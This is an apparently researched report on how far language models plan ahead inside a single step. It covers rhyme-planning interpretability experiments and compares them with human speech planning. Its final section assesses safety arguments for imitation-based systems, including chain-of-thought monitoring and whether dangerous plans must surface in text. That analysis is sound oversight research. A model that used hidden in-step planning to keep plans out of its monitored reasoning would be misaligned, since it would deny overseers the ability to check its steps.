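Suppose three players face the same position. Each plays the best move 40% of the time and makes a blunder the other 60%, usually a different blunder from the other two players. If each always makes the same blunder, a network trained on all three learns to give the best move a probability of 40% and each blunder 20%. At temperature 1, it plays the best move as often as the players do, but near temperature zero it plays the best move every time, because low temperature acts as a majority vote among the players. If all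 three players favored the same blunder, the network would give that blunder 60% and play it every time near temperature zero.

The method therefore needs sources whose mistakes differ. Zhang and colleagues found that moves in common positions varied less in the games with higher rating limits, and they suggest this is why the 1500 network did not improve on its sources. They could not measure variety in most middlegame positions, because nearly every such position occurs only once. The 1000 network played Stockfish's top move 29.6% of the time at the lowest temperature, up from 22.6% at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature raised its estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points per position on average, but by much more in a few positions where a blunder would have greatly reduced that chance.

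A rating of 1500 is well within the human range. The experiment shows that a model can outperform its sources by avoiding their mistakes, but Zhang and colleagues stress that it gives no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied further ways a model can outdo its sources. They trained models on text by simulated experts who each knew only part of a large set of invented facts. When 100 experts each knew a random 20% of the facts and made independent mistakes about the rest, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at low temperature. At temperature 1, it did about as well as a single expert, as the earlier theory predicts.

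A model can also outperform the experts it imitates when they write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each always right about their own subject and always wrong about the other's, and each writes 90% of the text on their own subject. On a test with equal numbers of questions from both fields, each expert gets 50%. A model that copies the text gets 90%, even at temperature 1, because it gives the lawyer's answer to 90% of the legal questions and the cryptographer's answer to 90% of the cryptography questions. The earlier proof does not cover this case because it assumes that every expert is equally likely to write about every question.

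The hardest case is a question that no single expert can answer, because it requires two facts that different experts know. A model that had to answer without writing down the first fact got 34% of these questions right, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut. Varied phrasing in the training text raised the model's score to 37%. When the model could write out the first fact before answering, it got more than 60% right. In this experiment, written steps helped the model exceed its sources more than unwritten steps did.

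### What faithful imitation does limit

Imitation does limit a model's output if the imitation is perfect and the sampling is faithful. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. So if q equals p at every point and the software samples at temperature 1, the model's texts have the same distribution as human texts with the same beginning, and the same average score on any measure of quality. On any one question, this average cannot exceed that of the best source, although a model can do better than every source across many questions, as the lawyer and the cryptographer show. This result holds however much computation the network does in each step and however far ahead it plans.

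The bound compares the model with texts, though, and a text is not always what a person would produce if given its beginning. Given a product from Yudkowsky's list, a perfect imitator writes the right primes because every text on the list does, but a person who saw only the product could not. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, one commenter argued that a model trained to predict human chess games would only learn to play human chess. Tom Shlomi answered that this depends on the order in which a text gives its information. If the training games name the winner before listing the moves, a user can write that White wins and ask for the moves. A good enough predictor might then play better than any human. The bound applies to people only if the training text comes from people who saw the question before they answered it, as in Christiano's imitated deliberation.

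Real models imitate imperfectly, and small errors add up. If a model's loss is 0.01 bits per token above the minimum, its divergence from human text over 1,000 tokens is 10 bits. Training measures this error on human text, but when a model generates text, it has to continue from its own output. A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* described ChatGPT wrongly writing during a chess game that a queen had been captured, and then choosing moves as though it had been. Others replied that people also make and correct such mistakes, and that a model can learn to do the same. Formal guarantees for imitators have to allow for these errors. Reinforcement learning also changes the goal of training from matching human text to getting a high reward.

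Even without further training, the limit depends on how the software samples. The chess network with a limit of 1000 did the same computation in each step at temperature 1 as near temperature zero, but it outplayed the people it had learned from only near zero.

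## What planning has been found inside a single step

Training may reward a network for anticipating later words, but only experiments on its activations can show whether it plans them. Most of these experiments use rhyming couplets, because the first line limits the words that can end the second, so researchers know in advance which later word a plan would be about.

### Rhyme words at the line break

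Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, ran the experiment that most later work tries to repeat. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model, the line about the carrot and asked for a couplet. The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected it to improvise, combining the required sound with a suitable meaning only when it reached the last word.

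To check, they trained a transcoder with 30 million features and traced "rabbit" back to the features that contributed to it. At the line break, features for the sound at the end of the first line activated features for words that would fit, including "rabbit" and "habit".

A transcoder only approximates the network, so Lindsey and colleagues also changed the activations of Haiku itself. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they injected a feature for "green", taken from a different poem, the line ended in "green". They tried the same edit at every other position, and it affected the last word only at the line break. This rules out pure improvisation for this couplet, because if the network had chosen its rhyme only at the last word, an edit seven words earlier would not have changed it.

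The planned word also influenced the words before it. The "rabbit" features at the line break raised the probability of "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit, and suppressing them removed the comparison. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in the injected word 70% of the time. For example, with "green" injected, the model followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light" with "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

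It is less clear how often Haiku plans like this. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder had no features for the other planned words or the model does not always plan. Their tracing method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. The experiment is good evidence that Haiku can plan a whole line ahead, but it does not measure how often Haiku does so in ordinary writing.

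In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues tested the same couplet on the much larger Claude Opus 4.6. Their tool is a pair of language models. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

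At the line break, the description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. Such descriptions can contain false details, so the researchers tested this one by editing it. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese", converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the network's activation at the line break. With strong enough steering, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the edit worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues print one example, "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse", which differs from the original line only in its last two words. This shows that the representation at the line break affects the rhyme, but it is weaker evidence than the Haiku poems that the representation shapes the rest of the line.

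### What researchers count as planning

Later studies disagree about how common such planning is, partly because they define it differently. Hanna and Ameisen's definition requires a representation both to cause a later word (*forward planning*) and to shape the words leading up to it (*backward planning*).

*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two terms but adds a test of success. Planning succeeds if the words the network writes before the planned word make that word more likely. Researchers can check this from the text alone by deleting the last word of a line and seeing whether the model restores it.

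Nainani and colleagues define planning for a single feature. Every feature has a direction in the space of activations, d, and projecting d onto the vocabulary shows which tokens the feature promotes. If a later token *y* is among the top few, the feature encodes *y*. The researchers then subtract a multiple of this direction from the activation *h* at an earlier position,

h′ = h − αd,

and let the model write the rest again. The feature counts as a plan for *y* only if the edit changes the very next token, changes at least one token between that one and *y*, and removes *y* from the text. If it matters only in the step that outputs *y*, the model was improvising.

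Ma and Rui instead try to locate the plan. They call a place on the grid a *causally active planning site* if swapping in the hidden state from a run with a different rhyme redirects the output. They use the term *planning-compatible representation* where a probe can merely read the coming rhyme unusually well. Their test for a planning site measures only the rhyme that ends the line, so a network could pass it without any backward planning.

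None of these definitions quite separates a plan from a constraint. If a line ends in "light", the text already determines the sound that should end the next line, and any network that rhymes must use this fact somewhere. Choosing "night" from the words that fit is a further decision. Lindsey and colleagues found features for particular words, whereas most experiments on open-weight models swap one rhyme sound for another.

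### Redirecting the rhyme in open models

It is fairly easy to make an open model switch to another rhyme. Maar and colleagues tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters from Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen-3 families. They wrote prompts for ten rhyme sounds, with 85 first lines per sound for computing a steering vector and 20 for testing it. The vector is

v = 1.5 × (mean activation for the new rhyme − mean activation for the old rhyme),

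where both means come from the same layer and the same position near the end of the first line. The researchers added v at that single position and let the model write the second line. Nearly all the models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced a correct one. Only those that rhymed worst to begin with fell well short.

Hanna and Ameisen got a similar result with features. They collected 985 opening lines on 43 topics and, at the end of each line, suppressed the features for its rhyme and amplified the features for a different one. Qwen-3 with 14 billion parameters produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, while it rhymed correctly 60% of the time without steering.

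Successful steering at the last word of the first line proves only that the network looks up the word's sound there, because the edit resembles changing that word. If the edit makes the network treat "pain" as though it rhymed with "sick", even a model that improvises its rhyme at the last moment will end the next line on the "sick" sound.

### Whether the rest of the line prepares for the rhyme

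The words before the rhyme are better evidence of planning. Maar and colleagues took second lines that a model had written, removed the first line and the last word, and had the model fill the gap. The prompt then contained no request for a rhyme, but all 23 models still chose a word with the original rhyme sound more often than chance. The researchers estimated chance from how often other rhyme sounds appeared. When a line had been written under steering toward a new rhyme sound, models chose a word with that sound about as often as they chose the original sound for ordinary lines.

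Hanna and Ameisen ran a related test on the Qwen-3 models and got a largely negative result. They took lines the model had written with and without steering toward a new rhyme, removed the last word of each, and had the model complete them. When they steered the model during completion, it reached the new rhyme equally often from either kind of line. Without steering, it returned to the original rhyme in nearly 60% of the lines it had written under steering. Steering had changed the words in these lines, but the changed words were no better suited to the new rhyme.

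A difference in method may explain part of this conflict. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in the prompt, and the influence of its rhyme could hide a weak tendency in the second line. Their larger models did move in the expected direction, but only slightly.

Both teams also found that most of the computation for the rhyme happens late in the line. In Qwen-3, features that mark the approaching end of a line become active partway through the second line and direct attention back to the end of the first, from which the network retrieves the rhyme sound. In Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, two attention heads (units that copy information between positions) do much of this retrieval. They attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but usually affect the choice of words only near the end of the second line.

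Maar and colleagues analyzed four couplets in which steering had changed the second line before its last word. After "And stood for years, enduring", the model preferred "every trick" without steering and "sun and rain" with it. Transferring only the two heads' steered activations recovered 59% to 93% of steering's effect on the choice between continuations. In all four couplets, the steered and unsteered lines diverged two to five words before the end, so this is backward planning, but only over a phrase.

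While writing some couplets, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 activates features for a specific coming word, such as "night" before "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen amplified such features while the model continued simple children's stories. It sometimes wrote a whole phrase that suited the word, like "had a recurring dream", and larger models did this more often. But the effect depended heavily on how strongly they amplified the features, which appeared in only a small minority of couplets.

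### Where the rhyme is held

Edits at the line break worked in Haiku but had little effect in most of the open models tested. Ma and Rui tested the three large models described earlier and 11 smaller ones from the same families. Replacing the hidden states of all layers at once at the line break redirected 67% of the rhymes in Gemma-3-27B and between 0% and 7% in the other 13 models. The same edit at the last word of the first line worked in nearly all of them.

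Gemma-3-27B seems to move the rhyme from the last word to the line break partway through the network. Up to about layer 30 of 62, editing the last word changes the rhyme. After that, the effect drops sharply, and editing the line break begins to change the rhyme. Ma and Rui traced most of the transfer to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. When they passed the altered rhyme through only these heads, 57% of the lines took the new rhyme, compared with 63% when they replaced the whole hidden state at the best layer. Random sets of heads had no effect.

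These tests were small, but Ma and Rui found the same switch with steering vectors on a larger set, where edits at the line break succeeded 85% to 95% of the time. Another doubt is that an inserted representation might influence the network even if the network does not normally use that position. The timing of the switch is some evidence against this, because editing the last word should have kept working if the later layers still took the rhyme from it.

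Maar and colleagues found a strong effect at the line break in the same model and in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, which Ma and Rui did not test. Size alone can't explain the difference, because the smaller Gemma shows this effect and a Llama model nearly eight times as large does not. Nobody has yet identified which feature of Google's designs or training produces it.

A study of still smaller models shows that the position where an edit works can easily mislead. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) tested Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion, and at first reported a planning site like Haiku's. One prompt was a four-line verse that stopped after "And found a hidden passage", with only the rhyme missing. Suppressing the expected sound and injecting "around" at the last position of the prompt raised the probability of "around" to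 46%, while the same edit at any other position left it near zero.

In July 2026 Jacopin corrected the claim after further experiments showed that edits at the line break have no effect in these models. An edit at the last position of the prompt changes an immediate choice, because the next token is the rhyme itself, so the planning horizon is zero in the sense used in this report.

Jacopin uses the term "prolepsis" for when a network settles on an answer in early layers and does not correct it in later ones. "Early" refers to the order of computation within a single step, not to distance in the text. The evidence that particular late layers sustain the choice is weak. Gemma rhymed in 2 of 10 trials with all its layers and in none of 10 when Jacopin skipped layers 22 to 25, a difference that could easily be chance.

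Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot line to the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, which completed the rhyme with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No feature met their definition of planning. The features that promoted "habit" mattered only in the last step, where cues about sound and compulsion came together. So a model can complete the same couplet as Haiku without planning it.

### Articles, verbs and computer code

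The evidence for planning over very short distances is more consistent. Hanna and Ameisen checked whether the "accountant" features they had found might favor "an" directly, without reasoning back from the noun. When they amplified these features again while holding all the others fixed, the effect was much weaker, and the amplification hurt as often as it helped. The plan for the noun therefore seems to work partly through separate features that select the article.

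The network might also treat "an accountant" as one long word, in which case it would need no plan to produce "an". Hanna and Ameisen point to their sentences about dogs, where the network has to choose "is" before "1", because a verb and a number are much less likely to form a single unit. Planning did not extend equally well to every kind of agreement, and tests on the Spanish articles "el" and "la" were less successful.

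Maar and colleagues studied how models choose between "a" and "an" when answering questions. They used 20 pairs of nouns that need different articles, such as "eye" and "heart", and steered models from one noun to the other at the question mark. All 23 models shifted between "an" and "a" accordingly. This is compatible with Hanna and Ameisen's finding that Qwen-3 models with up to 1.7 billion parameters always write "a". Hanna and Ameisen tested whether a model reaches the right article unaided, while Maar and colleagues measured whether steering it toward another noun changes how often it uses each article. A mechanism too weak to change the model's first choice can still change that frequency.

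Models can plan somewhat further ahead in code. Nainani and colleagues examined 60 simple Python problems that the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B had solved. They found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and could not classify the other 36. In one problem, the program had to sort pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. When the model wrote a comma after the name of the list, a feature for the "1" that would appear eight tokens later was already active. Suppressing that feature made the model close the bracket instead, and the program failed its tests.

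Another of their examples is less convincing. The model had to compute a tetrahedral number, using the formula n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6, and the researchers traced a plan for the "2" back to the word "find" in the instructions. In their standard prompt, "find" comes before the words that name the problem, so a feature there can hardly hold a plan for this formula. The plan doesn't seem to start at "find", though suppressing a group of features that includes this one may still remove a real plan at later positions.

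The base model, which had no instruction tuning, solved all 11 of the improvised problems but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. On the tetrahedral problem, it had features for both the correct "2" and a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus sign, the model gave the right answer. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning mostly helps a model choose between plans it can already form. Maar and colleagues also found more planning in instruction-tuned models than in base models.

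### Grammars and paths through a graph

The horizon also varies with the task, as the comparison of an artificial grammar with path-finding showed. For that comparison, *Internal Planning in Language Models* used networks with the architecture of the smallest GPT-3, trained separately on each task. The researchers compressed two sets of activations into short codes, A for everything the network computed on the prompt and B for its final layer at a later output token. They then measured the mutual information,

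I(A; B) = Σ<sub>a,b</sub> p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))],

which is zero if the two codes are independent and grows as one becomes a better guide to the other. In the grammar, it fell to about a fifth of its starting value within ten tokens.

In the path-finding task, the prompt lists a graph's connections in random order, and the network writes a path from a start node to a goal. On short paths, the activations over the prompt contained more information about the second intermediate node than about the first. One would expect this if the network worked backward from the goal, as a person might.

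Each graph had two correct paths and a decoy that shared no nodes with them. When a network wrote one correct path, its activations over the prompt also carried information about the other. They carried 7.6 times as much information about that other path as about the decoy when the paths were short, and 1.45 times as much when they were longer. The network had apparently worked out an alternative that it never wrote down. But the researchers did not intervene on the activations, so these figures do not show that the network used the information about later nodes or about the alternative path.

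*The Depth Ceiling* uses a task designed to require planning within a single step. Each graph has a central node with several branches of equal length. Given the node at the end of one branch, the model must name the first node on that branch. Nothing near the center shows which branch is right, so the model has to trace the connections along the whole branch before it answers. Small networks trained from scratch learned to handle branches three nodes long, and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B handled branches of five. GPT-5.4 handled branches of seven when given a few examples in the prompt, with its written reasoning turned off.

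A length counted if a model beat random guessing for at least one number of branches, so GPT-5.4's result of seven does not mean it solved that length reliably. These lengths measure how much work a model can do in one step, not its planning horizon. Models trained to write the path out solved branches 20 nodes long after only 20 training updates.

### How one model can both plan and not plan

Results from the Qwen-3 family show how these findings fit together. Ma and Rui could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break in the family's largest model, but changing those activations had no effect. Maar and colleagues could steer the rhyme from the end of the first line, and found that the words before the rhyme tended to shift to suit it. Hanna and Ameisen found that the smaller models could aim for a rhyme but seldom chose earlier words to lead up to it. A network could produce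 all these results if it keeps the rhyme sound available from the start, retrieves it near the end of the line, and then arranges the last few words. Whether that counts as planning depends on the definition.

Negative results also depend on which tools researchers use and where they apply them. Jacopin tried six other methods of changing the rhyme in Gemma 2 2B, and all of them failed. One was a steering vector much like the one that worked for Maar and colleagues. It may have failed because Jacopin applied it just before the rhyme, while Maar and colleagues applied theirs at the end of the previous line.

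The small open models are also a poor guide to the strongest ones. Planning generally increased with size in these experiments, and Hanna and Ameisen suggest that training may matter too. In pretraining, a badly chosen "a" doesn't affect what follows, because the true text replaces it. In reinforcement learning, the model continues from its own choices, which may encourage more planning. Newer models receive much more of this training.

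Opus 4.6 is the most capable model in which any of these studies changed a planned word, and the published test covers one couplet. GPT-5.4 was included only in the graph test, which uses the model's answers, not its activations. None of the studies searched for planned words inside an OpenAI model, a Gemini model or a Claude model newer than Opus 4.6, and none included later systems such as GPT-6 Astra. Outsiders cannot fill this gap by themselves because only a closed model's developer has the access needed to change its activations.

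Each horizon below is the longest that the study supports for the task named, and the models may be able to plan further ahead.

| Study | Models | Task | Horizon found | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Couplets | One line; "rabbit" comes seven words after the line break | Intervention; earlier words also change |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | One couplet | One line | Intervention; works about half the time |
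| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | Articles and verbs | One token past the current word | Intervention |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | Couplets | One line for the rhyme sound; a short phrase for the words leading to it | Intervention |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models, 1B to 32B | Couplets | One line for the rhyme sound; two to five words for the preparation in four analyzed couplets | Intervention and restoring deleted words |
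| Ma and Rui | 14 open models, 0.6B to 70B | Couplets | About eight tokens from the line break, in Gemma-3-27B only | Intervention; final rhyme only |
| Jacopin | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B | Four-line verses | None beyond the next token | Intervention |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | Carrot couplet | None found | Intervention |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | Python problems | Eight tokens in the sorting example | Intervention |
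| *Internal Planning in Language Models* | Small networks trained for the test | Artificial grammar | Mostly the next few tokens; information falls to a fifth by ten | Correlation |
| *Internal Planning in Language Models* | Small networks trained for the test | Path-finding | Up to four nodes between start and goal | Correlation |

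## How planning in a step compares with planning by a human speaker

Whether a one-line planning horizon is long depends on how far ahead people plan when they talk. Psychologists have studied this for decades, often by timing how long people take to begin a sentence. If a difficult word near the end delays the start, the speaker must have at least partly processed that word before speaking.

### From message to speech

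Most theories divide speaking into stages. The speaker forms a message, which is the content they want to convey, before putting it into words. They then choose words, give them grammatical roles and put them in order, and then work out the sounds and articulate them. *Syntactic flexibility and planning scope* cites an average of 600 milliseconds to prepare a word and a conversational speed of 4.23 syllables per second for Dutch. At that speed, people say about two and a half syllables in 600 milliseconds, so they have to prepare later words while saying earlier ones to avoid pausing before every word.

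Speakers plan further ahead at some stages of producing a sentence than at others. *How Incremental Is Language Production?* (Ferreira and Swets, 2002) describes an experiment in which Dutch speakers heard a distracting word while preparing a simple sentence. A distractor related in meaning to either the subject or the object delayed the start of speech. A distractor that sounded like one of the nouns interfered only if that noun was the subject. The speakers had apparently chosen both nouns before they began speaking, but had prepared the sounds of only the first.

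Other experiments have found both wider and narrower planning. In the studies that Konopka (2012) reviews in *Planning ahead*, a longer second clause sometimes delayed the start of the whole sentence, and sometimes only the first noun affected when speakers started. In Konopka's own experiments, speakers producing phrases like "the axe and the saw" normally planned one noun in advance, but they planned both if they had just used the same sentence structure and the first noun came to mind easily. *A Cross-Linguistic Study of Individual Differences in Speech Planning* concludes that speech may have no fixed unit of planning. In much of this work, then, speakers plan their words a phrase or less ahead, but they can plan further.

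Speakers plan the message further ahead. In *Scope of Message Planning*, Konopka (2025) tracked the eyes of 51 English speakers as they described pictures such as a tailor cutting a dress. Some pictures contained a second dress, so the speaker had to say "the long dress" or "the dress with sleeves". Within 600 milliseconds of seeing a picture with two dresses, speakers were already looking less at the tailor than when there was only one, even though the dress comes last in the English sentence and they could have ignored it until they were talking. They also began to speak 156 milliseconds later, where the average time to begin was about two seconds.

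This early plan was coarse. When the dress needed a long description, speakers tended to put off working out the details. Konopka suggests that they first register what the object is and that they will need to distinguish it from another, then add the distinguishing detail later. Part of the delay before speech may come from looking rather than planning, because visually complicated objects delayed speech by about 150 milliseconds even when speakers did not have to mention the extra detail.

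### Time pressure and changes of plan

Ferreira and Swets showed how much a speaker's planning horizon depends on circumstances. They asked people to add two numbers, such as 21 and 26, and say the result. One group of 32 said only the number, another said "Forty-seven is the answer", and a third said "The answer is forty-seven". People in the third group could have started talking at once and done the sum while saying "The answer is". But all three groups took about 2.3 seconds to begin, and harder sums delayed them all, so they had evidently finished the calculation before they spoke.

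In a second experiment, 50 people had to use the third form while a bar on the screen shrank toward a loud beep. On the same problems, they started speaking after 634 milliseconds instead of 2,281, and still got about 96% right. They took longer to say the sentence, 1,771 milliseconds instead of 1,232, so they were doing more of the calculation while speaking. Even so, a harder final digit delayed the start by 26 milliseconds. Ferreira and Swets conclude that speakers choose how far to plan according to the situation, but still plan somewhat ahead when rushed. However, the instructions fixed the first three words, so the speakers had little to plan except the number. Someone composing a whole sentence under the same pressure might not plan as far ahead.

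People can also change a sentence after they have begun it. *Processes of incremental message planning during conversation* (Brown-Schmidt and Konopka, 2014) reports two experiments with 36 speakers each. The speakers told a partner which pictures on a grid were moving, for example "the star and the small dog". They needed the word "small" only because the grid also contained a larger dog, and eye tracking showed when they first looked at the larger dog. If they noticed it while saying "the star", they added "small" as fluently as if they had seen it before speaking, but if they noticed it later, they often hesitated or corrected themselves. Brown-Schmidt and Konopka caution that verbs and the main participants in an event may be harder to change midway than adjectives.

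### Five dimensions

| Dimension | Human speakers | Language models | Data on both sides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance ahead | Often a phrase or less for words; the end of a short sentence for the message | One token past the current word for articles; up to a line for rhymes | Yes, but mostly from different tasks |
| Alternatives held at once | Competing sentence structures; no reliable count | Several candidate rhymes; no reliable count | Yes, but not in comparable units |
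| Stage of commitment | Content before words, words before sounds | In couplets, the rhyme sound before the word | Yes, but from different tasks |
| Ability to revise | Speakers can fluently add an adjective midway | Little evidence about plans already under way | Mainly human |
| Cost of planning | Later starts, slower speech and use of memory | No extra time within a step; other costs unknown | Mainly human |

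The planning distances are similar in the human and model examples. In Konopka's sentence "The tailor is cutting the long dress", "dress" is the seventh word, and "rabbit" is the seventh word of the line Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote to complete a couplet. But the speaker had a picture of the dress, while Haiku had to come up with the rabbit. The speaker may also have registered only an object, whereas Haiku had activated a particular word.

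The most comparable task for human speakers and language models is choosing between "a" and "an". Spalek, Bock and Schriefers (2010), in *A purple giraffe is faster than a purple elephant*, found that the sound of a later noun affects how quickly people produce the article. The vowel at the start of "elephant" apparently favors "an" even though "purple", the word after the article, requires "a". People therefore have some information about the noun's sound two words before they say it. Running the same phrases through a language model would allow a direct comparison and show whether the noun also interferes with the model's choice of article when an adjective separates them.

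People consider alternatives too. Ferreira and Swets cite a study in which speakers took longer to start a sentence when its word order was rare for its verb, which suggests that two structures were competing. *How language production shapes language form and comprehension* says that speakers have to settle on one form quickly and suppress the others, or they would produce blends such as "some hammer and a batteries". A network could also blend alternatives over a whole line, but at each step it can leave several words probable and let the software draw one. Part of the choice therefore happens outside the network, in a random draw that has no obvious counterpart in theories of speech.

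When Haiku wrote couplets, it seemed to reverse the usual order of human speech. Its features for the rhyme sound activated candidate words, whereas speakers normally choose a word before preparing its sound. This difference may come from the task rather than the planner, because rhyming forces anyone to consider sounds early, and none of these speech experiments asked people to compose verse.

Neither a model nor a speaker can take back a word, but both can add a correction. A speaker, however, can notice a second dog halfway through a sentence, while a model writing a line receives nothing new except its own last token. In the rhyme experiments, researchers mostly changed the plan before the line began. To test revision, researchers could insert an unexpected word mid-line and measure whether the network switches to a rhyme that fits that word.

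The clearest difference is that human speakers need more time or memory to plan further ahead, and Konopka cites evidence that they plan less when something else occupies their attention. A standard transformer takes no longer over a step when some of the computation concerns a later word, and it doesn't have to rehearse a plan to keep it available. Planning might still use capacity that the network needs for something else, but the rhyme and article experiments did not measure such a trade-off.

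### Speakers and writers

A speaker may be the wrong comparison for a model. Like a speaker, a model produces words in order and cannot erase them, but much of the text it learned to predict comes from writers who could revise.

There is less research on how writers plan than on how speakers do. In experiments with short phrases, writers prepared at least two words before they started, much as speakers do. Earlier work on sentences that open with two joined nouns had used only speech, so Roeser, Torrance and Baguley compared writing and speech directly in three experiments in *Advance planning in written and spoken sentence production* (2019). In *Flow in mind, flow in fingers*, Roeser and Torrance attribute fluent writing to people planning successive units in parallel, and recommend studying texts of several sentences. But timing a first draft does not capture editing, so a model could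 plan much further ahead than any speaker and still fall short of the planning reflected in its training text.

### Better prediction and human reading

If training on human text made networks process language as people do, networks that predict text better should also be better models of human readers. Researchers can test this with surprisal, which is the training loss for a single word. People tend to read surprising words more slowly, so a model with humanlike expectations should predict where they slow down.

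According to *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026), studies up to about 2020 tended to find that larger models, and models that predicted text better, fit human reading times more closely. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found the reverse in two families of open models, testing five GPT-Neo models and eight OPT models. On two sets of reading data, the fit got steadily worse as perplexity fell, meaning as the models predicted text better. The larger models gave names too high a probability, so the reading times predicted for names were too short. Oh and Schuler attribute this to large models memorizing sequences from their training text.

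Oh (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, varied model size and amount of training separately. Most models of contemporary size predicted human reading times best after about two billion tokens of training, which is very little by current standards, and predicted them less well after further training. Very small models followed this pattern less clearly, which suggests that a network needs a certain capacity to match human expectations at all. The 2026 paper found the best fit when a model's predictions resembled those of n-gram models, which rely on how often short word sequences occur. It also cites evidence that adding word frequency improves predictions of reading times more when the language model is better.

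These studies are about reading, so they don't show how far a model plans when it writes. They also compare output probabilities, not internal processes. A model trained on thousands of occurrences of a rare name may assign it a higher probability than a reader would, even if both use the same method to predict words. The studies do rule out the assumption that each reduction in loss makes a network more like a human reader.

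### Good at chess for which reasons?

Conjecture's standard for cognitive emulation was a system that is good at chess for the same reasons people are. One test case is Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program that normally combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, switched off the search and studied the network, which picks a move in a single forward pass. The network alone reached a rating above 2600 on Lichess, which few people attain. Leela learned by playing against itself, so it shows what a step can contain but not what imitating people produces.

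Jenner and colleagues selected 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version did not. They then replaced Leela's activations for one square at a time with activations from a slightly altered board. Replacing those for the square Leela would move to after the opponent's reply had an unusually large effect. In one layer, this reduced the odds of the right first move enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. A probe identified that later move with 92% accuracy. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play.

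People also look ahead in chess, so the reasons match at this level of description, but the details differ. A player can work through several lines of play for minutes and explain them afterwards, while the network has 15 layers and leaves no readable record. The network also makes mistakes that would be strange in a person. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that the network favored after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, a middle layer had the solution but the final output was a different move. Nearly half of these solutions led to checkmate. The look-ahead worked normally, but later layers shifted toward safer play, and steering the network away from that preference recovered 71.7% of the solutions. A player who had found a forced checkmate would rarely reject it because another move looked safer.

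### Further and differently

The evidence so far does not show that language models plan further ahead than speakers. In ordinary text, Ma and Rui's probes detected nothing beyond word frequencies eight tokens ahead. The longest horizons come from verse, where a line is about as long as the sentences whose last noun speakers already take into account when they start speaking. Tests of stronger models could change this, but researchers would also have to give people and models the same task to tell which plans further. The chess results can't be compared with speech because Leela's lookahead is measured in moves, not words.

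There is a better case that models plan differently from human speakers, though not entirely so. Some open models keep a rhyme sound available from the start of a line and retrieve it only near the end, which resembles a speaker who has a rough message early and finds the words later. The clearest difference is in the effort planning takes. This difference follows from how a transformer works, however far ahead further experiments show models plan. Hurry or distraction can shorten a speaker's plan, but neither has an equivalent inside a forward pass. So even if a model's planning horizon matched a speaker's, nothing built into the model would keep it there as the model improved.

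## Which safety claims survive

A planning horizon affects each claim in the safety case for imitation differently. Conjecture claimed that its systems would stay within human ability, fail as people fail, and be able to take a person's place. Process supervision and chain-of-thought monitoring rely on people being able to check each step and on dangerous plans having to appear in the text.

| Claim | If a model plans further than a speaker | If it plans equally far by a different mechanism |
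|---|---|---|
| Capability stays in the human range | Needs faithful imitation or direct tests of ability | Needs the same support |
| Failures are humanlike | Weaker, but many failures stay familiar | Fails unless tests show otherwise |
| The system can stand in for a person | Holds where only the finished work counts | Holds where only the finished work counts |
| People can check each step | Holds if each step does little work | Holds if each step does little work |
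| Dangerous plans must appear in the text | Holds for plans too long to work out in one step | Holds for the same plans, if words keep their ordinary meaning |

### Ability, failure and substitution

A longer planning horizon does little by itself to raise the limit on a model's ability. A model whose texts have the same distribution as human texts can't do better than its best source on any one question, however far ahead it plans. Conjecture wanted a different limit, based on understanding every part of the system. An unexpectedly long horizon is a bigger problem for that limit because it is an ability the builders didn't know about. The company said it worried that a system might move from harmless abilities to dangerous ones without anyone noticing.

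Giving a model the same planning horizon as a person would not guarantee that it accomplishes no more than a person could. Hurry and distraction shorten a person's plans but not a model's, so a person and a model with equal horizons at the start of a week could differ greatly in what they get done by the end of it.

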